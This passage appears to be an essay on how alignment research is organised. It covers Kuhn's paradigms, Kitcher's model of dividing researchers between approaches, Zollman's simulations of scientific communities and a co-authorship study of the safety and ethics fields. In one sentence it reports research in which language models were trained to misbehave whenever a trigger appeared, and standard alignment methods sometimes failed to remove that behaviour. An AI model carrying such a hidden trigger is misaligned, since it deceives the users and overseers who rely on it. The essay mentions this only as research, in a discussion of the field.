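Fundamental science may not be reliably beneficial. Atomic physics, for example, led to nuclear weapons. One reader who raised this example estimated a 55 per cent chance, or 60 at best, that it was better for a given major advance to come when it did than later. The same worry applies to a science of intelligence. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that people have little hope of aligning smarter-than-human AI without such a science, but that it would probably make AI more powerful long before it solved alignment. Interpretability research has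 already had some of this effect. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field by listing cases in which it led to better models. In one case, the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in the text, helped researchers design better models of another type.

In 2026 Ngo named the theory of agents as the only part of alignment research he considers reliably good to promote, because some interpretability work might advance capabilities. When a reader objected that good theory would do so too, he called this a deep gap in his case that he still had to bridge. Wei Dai, who thinks solving well-understood safety problems can do harm, had similarly argued in a 2025 discussion that curiosity drove much of the AI progress that now worries people, and that a curious researcher who ignores strategy might make things worse.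 Ngo answered that the early AI researchers had at least tried to understand thought, and that the field put this aim on hold when it began to chase better scores. He admitted that this kind of explanation is easy to construct after the fact.

Nanda's team had already left some room for curiosity. It advised researchers to explore freely for a fixed period, then look for a proxy task, and to treat failure to find one after a genuine effort as a bad sign. One reader suggested an exception for people who can explain why a proxy should be hard to find and why the work is still worth continuing. A funder could apply the same exception to theorists, who would need to give a reason to continue, as Newton could have done, but would not need to list uses for their work.

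### Is alignment research "pre-paradigmatic"?

Ngo's picture of science, in which new concepts replace an old way of understanding a subject, draws on several philosophers, including Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn used "paradigm" for an achievement so impressive that other researchers take it as their model. It gives them problems, methods and standards for a good answer. They then do what he called normal science, which is mostly solving puzzles within the paradigm. If enough results don't fit, researchers lose confidence in the paradigm, and a rival may replace it in a scientific revolution.

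Before a field has its first paradigm, competing schools each argue from their own foundations. Kuhn's examples include the study of light before Newton. Many people say alignment is at this stage, and *There is no royal road to alignment*, by a philosopher of science, makes the same claim. The philosopher had hoped that philosophy could speed up the research, but concluded that it offers no shortcut and that researchers need to build and test more models.

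Leonard Dung disagrees with the label, at least for part of the field, in *Values in science and AI alignment research*. He considers only experimental research on real AI systems. Researchers in this area work on a distinctive set of techniques, such as RLHF and training a strong model on a weaker one's answers. They also make causal claims that should hold beyond a single experiment, and they build on one another's results. For example, one team trained language models to misbehave whenever a prompt contained a trigger, and found that standard alignment methods sometimes failed to remove the behaviour. Dung concludes that some strands of this research are unified enough for philosophers to study as a science.

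That is a lower standard than Kuhn's, because researchers can share techniques without agreeing on their field's foundations. Dung himself doubts whether alignment has a single subject matter. Researchers distinguish alignment from capability, but RLHF improves both. They also disagree about how much the alignment of current systems reveals about systems far more capable than people.

The role of values, Dung's main topic, is a further reason for doubt. Calling a model helpful is partly a value judgement. Someone might think that users underrate how helpful long, careful answers are, because such answers take effort to read. On that view, a model trained on users' ratings is less aligned than its test results indicate. Two teams could use the same method and the same data and still disagree about whether it worked. None of the experimental papers he uses as examples mentions in its abstract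 that its conclusions depend on ethical assumptions.

Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, thinks people misunderstand and overuse the term "pre-paradigmatic". John Wentworth had advised researchers in pre-paradigmatic fields to work hard to explain their ways of thinking to one another. Kwa replied that, for Kuhn, a paradigm wins by solving problems that the whole field considers urgent. In Kwa's view, researchers should therefore find out which problems other camps care about, then use their own methods to solve them.

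Kwa also questions whether Kuhn's theory fits alignment. The theory rests on selected historical cases, and Kwa knows of no study that has tested it systematically. Kuhn wrote mostly about sciences such as physics, whose researchers can disagree even about what counts as an explanation. People in AI safety want a particular product, superintelligence that is good for humanity, so they agree more about the goal than about how to reach it. Kwa expects theories of AI agents to resemble biology more than physics, with many details left to work out after the main ideas are clear. Until recently, researchers also had no capable artificial agents to study. Kwa thinks Kuhn's ideas suit interpretability better than alignment as a whole.

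The point about agreed ends is doubtful once the field includes people who study bias and other present harms, and Dung's example suggests that even "helpful" can divide people who use the same method. But Kwa's practical advice is sound whether or not the label fits. If the debate method caught a fault that interpretability researchers had failed to find, they would have a reason to take debate seriously without first accepting its proponents' view of AI.

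### Dividing ten researchers between two approaches

When nobody knows which approach is right, researchers have to decide how many of them should work on each. The philosopher Philip Kitcher studied this problem in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He pointed out that the best division for a community can differ from the one that results when each member picks the approach most likely to be right.

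Suppose ten safety researchers can choose between two approaches that rest on rival premises, exactly one of which is true. The first premise has a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4. If an approach's premise is true, each researcher who works on it halves the remaining chance that it fails. With *n* people on the first approach, the chance that the field succeeds is

0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰⁻ⁿ).

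| People on the first approach | People on the second | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 59.9% |
| 9 | 1 | 79.9% |
| 8 | 2 | 89.8% |
| 6 | 4 | 96.6% |
| 5 | 5 | 96.9% |

The ten succeed about 60 per cent of the time if they all work from the likelier premise, and about 97 per cent of the time if five work on each approach. The tenth person on the first approach adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of success, but would add 20 points by moving to the second, even while believing that its premise is probably false.

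Kitcher argued that ambition could produce a good division of labour without a planner. Suppose the researchers care only about credit, and everyone on the successful approach has an equal chance of getting it. The first approach offers each person better odds until it becomes crowded. With these numbers, nobody gains by switching once six people are on the first approach and four are on the second. The group's chance of success is then 96.6 per cent, almost the best possible. Ten people who cared only about backing the likelier premise would do far worse.

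In alignment, nobody can be sure when an approach has succeeded, so credit tends to go to visible results. *The Field of AI Alignment* describes two hypothetical researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly realises that she is making no progress, and leaves for governance work. Bob works on debate and stays because he has some small results, even though, according to the essay, they don't address any likely bottleneck. If enough people behave like this, the field drifts towards whatever produces results soonest. The essay's criticism of debate may be too harsh, as later proofs have removed one of the main theoretical obstacles to debate. The mechanism is still plausible, and a funder could counter it by funding work on some hard problems over longer periods.

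The example's dramatic numbers also depend on the assumption that each researcher halves the remaining chance of failure. If each removed only a tenth of it, ten people on the first approach would succeed 39 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for the best division, seven and three. Splitting researchers between approaches helps most when adding people to one approach soon stops making much difference, which may not be true of very hard problems.

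An approach may also need a minimum number of people. Suppose the first four on each approach only get it started, and the halving begins with the fifth. Ten people on the first approach would then succeed 59 per cent of the time, while five on each would succeed only 50 per cent of the time. A small field that tries every approach may therefore have too few people on each to succeed at any of them.

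The model leaves out several other things that matter in AI safety. Both premises could be false, or the two approaches could work better together, as layers of defence are supposed to. Researchers differ in skill and can't switch subjects overnight. Some approaches could do harm, which was Ngo's concern. The probabilities are also disputed, and they change as results come in.

### When everyone sees the same results

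Starting in 2007, the philosopher Kevin Zollman used computer simulations to study how a scientific community learns from results as they arrive. Each simulated scientist repeatedly chooses between two methods without knowing which works better. She tries the one that looks more promising, then updates her beliefs using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with.

Communities in which everyone saw everyone's results settled on a method faster, but they chose the worse one more often. A few unlucky results could persuade everybody to drop the better method, and then nobody collected the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. In sparser networks, some people kept working on the unpopular method for longer. Stubborn scientists gave well-connected communities similar protection, but scientists who were both stubborn and poorly connected could take far too long to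 agree. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor later found in simulations that limiting communication helps only in a narrow range of cases, mostly when the better method is hard to identify.

Zollman's historical example is stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in the stomachs of more than a thousand patients, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The study had used an unsuitable stain. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize for it.

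Something similar seems to have happened with neurons in interpretability: after most of the field came to believe that neurons were unreadable, it gathered little evidence that could have shown otherwise. Zollman's work is also a reason to keep some people on complete reverse-engineering now that the teams at DeepMind and Anthropic have both turned to more immediate uses. Because researchers at the two companies read each other's papers, they could easily make the same mistake.

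### One plan or many

Some people think the field already has too much variety and needs one central plan. One of them, who came to AI safety from business, asked about 30 people in the field what the overall plan was and found no consensus. Many had not thought about how their work fitted into an overall plan. This advocate compares them to a carpenter who spends months on a beautiful door and then learns that the building will have no walls.

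The main argument for a public plan is that it would reveal gaps in the field's work. If researchers invented a method that keeps even misaligned superintelligence under control, somebody would still have to make every developer use it, and the plan's advocate thinks too few people are working on that. Even a bad plan would reveal such gaps, because people could see where it fails. The proposed plan is a "living" document, with a few broad steps at the top and more detail underneath, that critics can replace only by offering something better.

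The advocate also raises the main objection, that if everyone follows one plan and its basic assumption is wrong, the whole field fails together. Agreement would also be hard to reach. A supporter of the idea looked at a website that collects alignment plans and found only one that readers had scored above zero. The advocate answers that the shared plan could be to pursue a variety of approaches, at least for a few years.

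That answer makes the proposal much more reasonable, but it is no longer a plan for deciding which approach people should believe in. In the example with ten researchers, nobody has to settle which premise is true. Each person only needs to know roughly how many others are working on each approach and which necessary jobs nobody is doing. A shared map could show this, and UK AISI's Alignment Team wants something close to it. The case for central direction is stronger for jobs that every approach depends on, such as getting developers to adopt a method, because success on either approach is worth little if nobody does them.

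Funders can unintentionally turn a description of the field into a plan for it. If they all treat the same approach as the leading one and fund only that, they will leave no one working on the alternatives. A funder who wants variety should therefore pay some people to continue with an approach that most of the field doubts, and agree on a date to review it.

### Safety and ethics

Nobody planned the division between AI safety and AI ethics research. In a December 2025 study, Roytburg and Miller measured how rarely researchers in the two areas write papers together. They searched conference papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check whether each matching paper belonged. They called a paper "pure" if all its matching keywords came from one list and "mixed" if it used both. Of the papers they kept, 609 were mixed, and the rest were split almost evenly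 between pure safety and pure ethics. They sorted the 20,690 authors the same way, by the keywords in all their papers.

They drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked those who had written together. Their main finding was that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one side, compared with about half if the pure safety and pure ethics authors in the network had chosen partners at random. The two sides were also further apart than chance would predict. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs with one author from each side were connected by five or fewer links, compared with 21.5 per cent when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels.

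The headline figure of 83.1 per cent needs care, because 51 per cent of the authors in the network were mixed. The separate figures for safety (73.5 per cent) and ethics (68.2 per cent) combine to give exactly 83.1 per cent if every collaboration is within safety, within ethics or between the two. The calculation therefore apparently either leaves out the mixed authors or assigns each of them to a side. But a single ethics keyword in a career of safety papers is enough to make an author mixed, so the 51 per cent probably exaggerates how many people work in both.

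Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between AI safety and AI ethics is fragile because it depends on a few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the two fields. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. A few prolific authors connect most of this network, whatever their subject, so the 58 per cent figure is only weak evidence that the link between safety and ethics is especially fragile.

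The study measures co-authorship, so it misses what a safety researcher may learn from reading ethics papers without ever working with the people who wrote them. The separation is still large enough to matter. Zollman's argument for keeping groups apart does not justify it, because that argument applies to people testing rival answers to the same question, and safety and ethics researchers mostly study different harms. Where their problems overlap, they could often use each other's methods.

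Roytburg and Miller suggest testing whether a model can both resist jailbreaks and treat social groups fairly, and creating conference tracks with reviewers from both AI safety and AI ethics. They also point out that people auditing a system for bias could use interpretability tools to see how it reaches its decisions. Ethics researchers, in turn, have experience involving the public in design, which could help developers decide whose values a model should follow.
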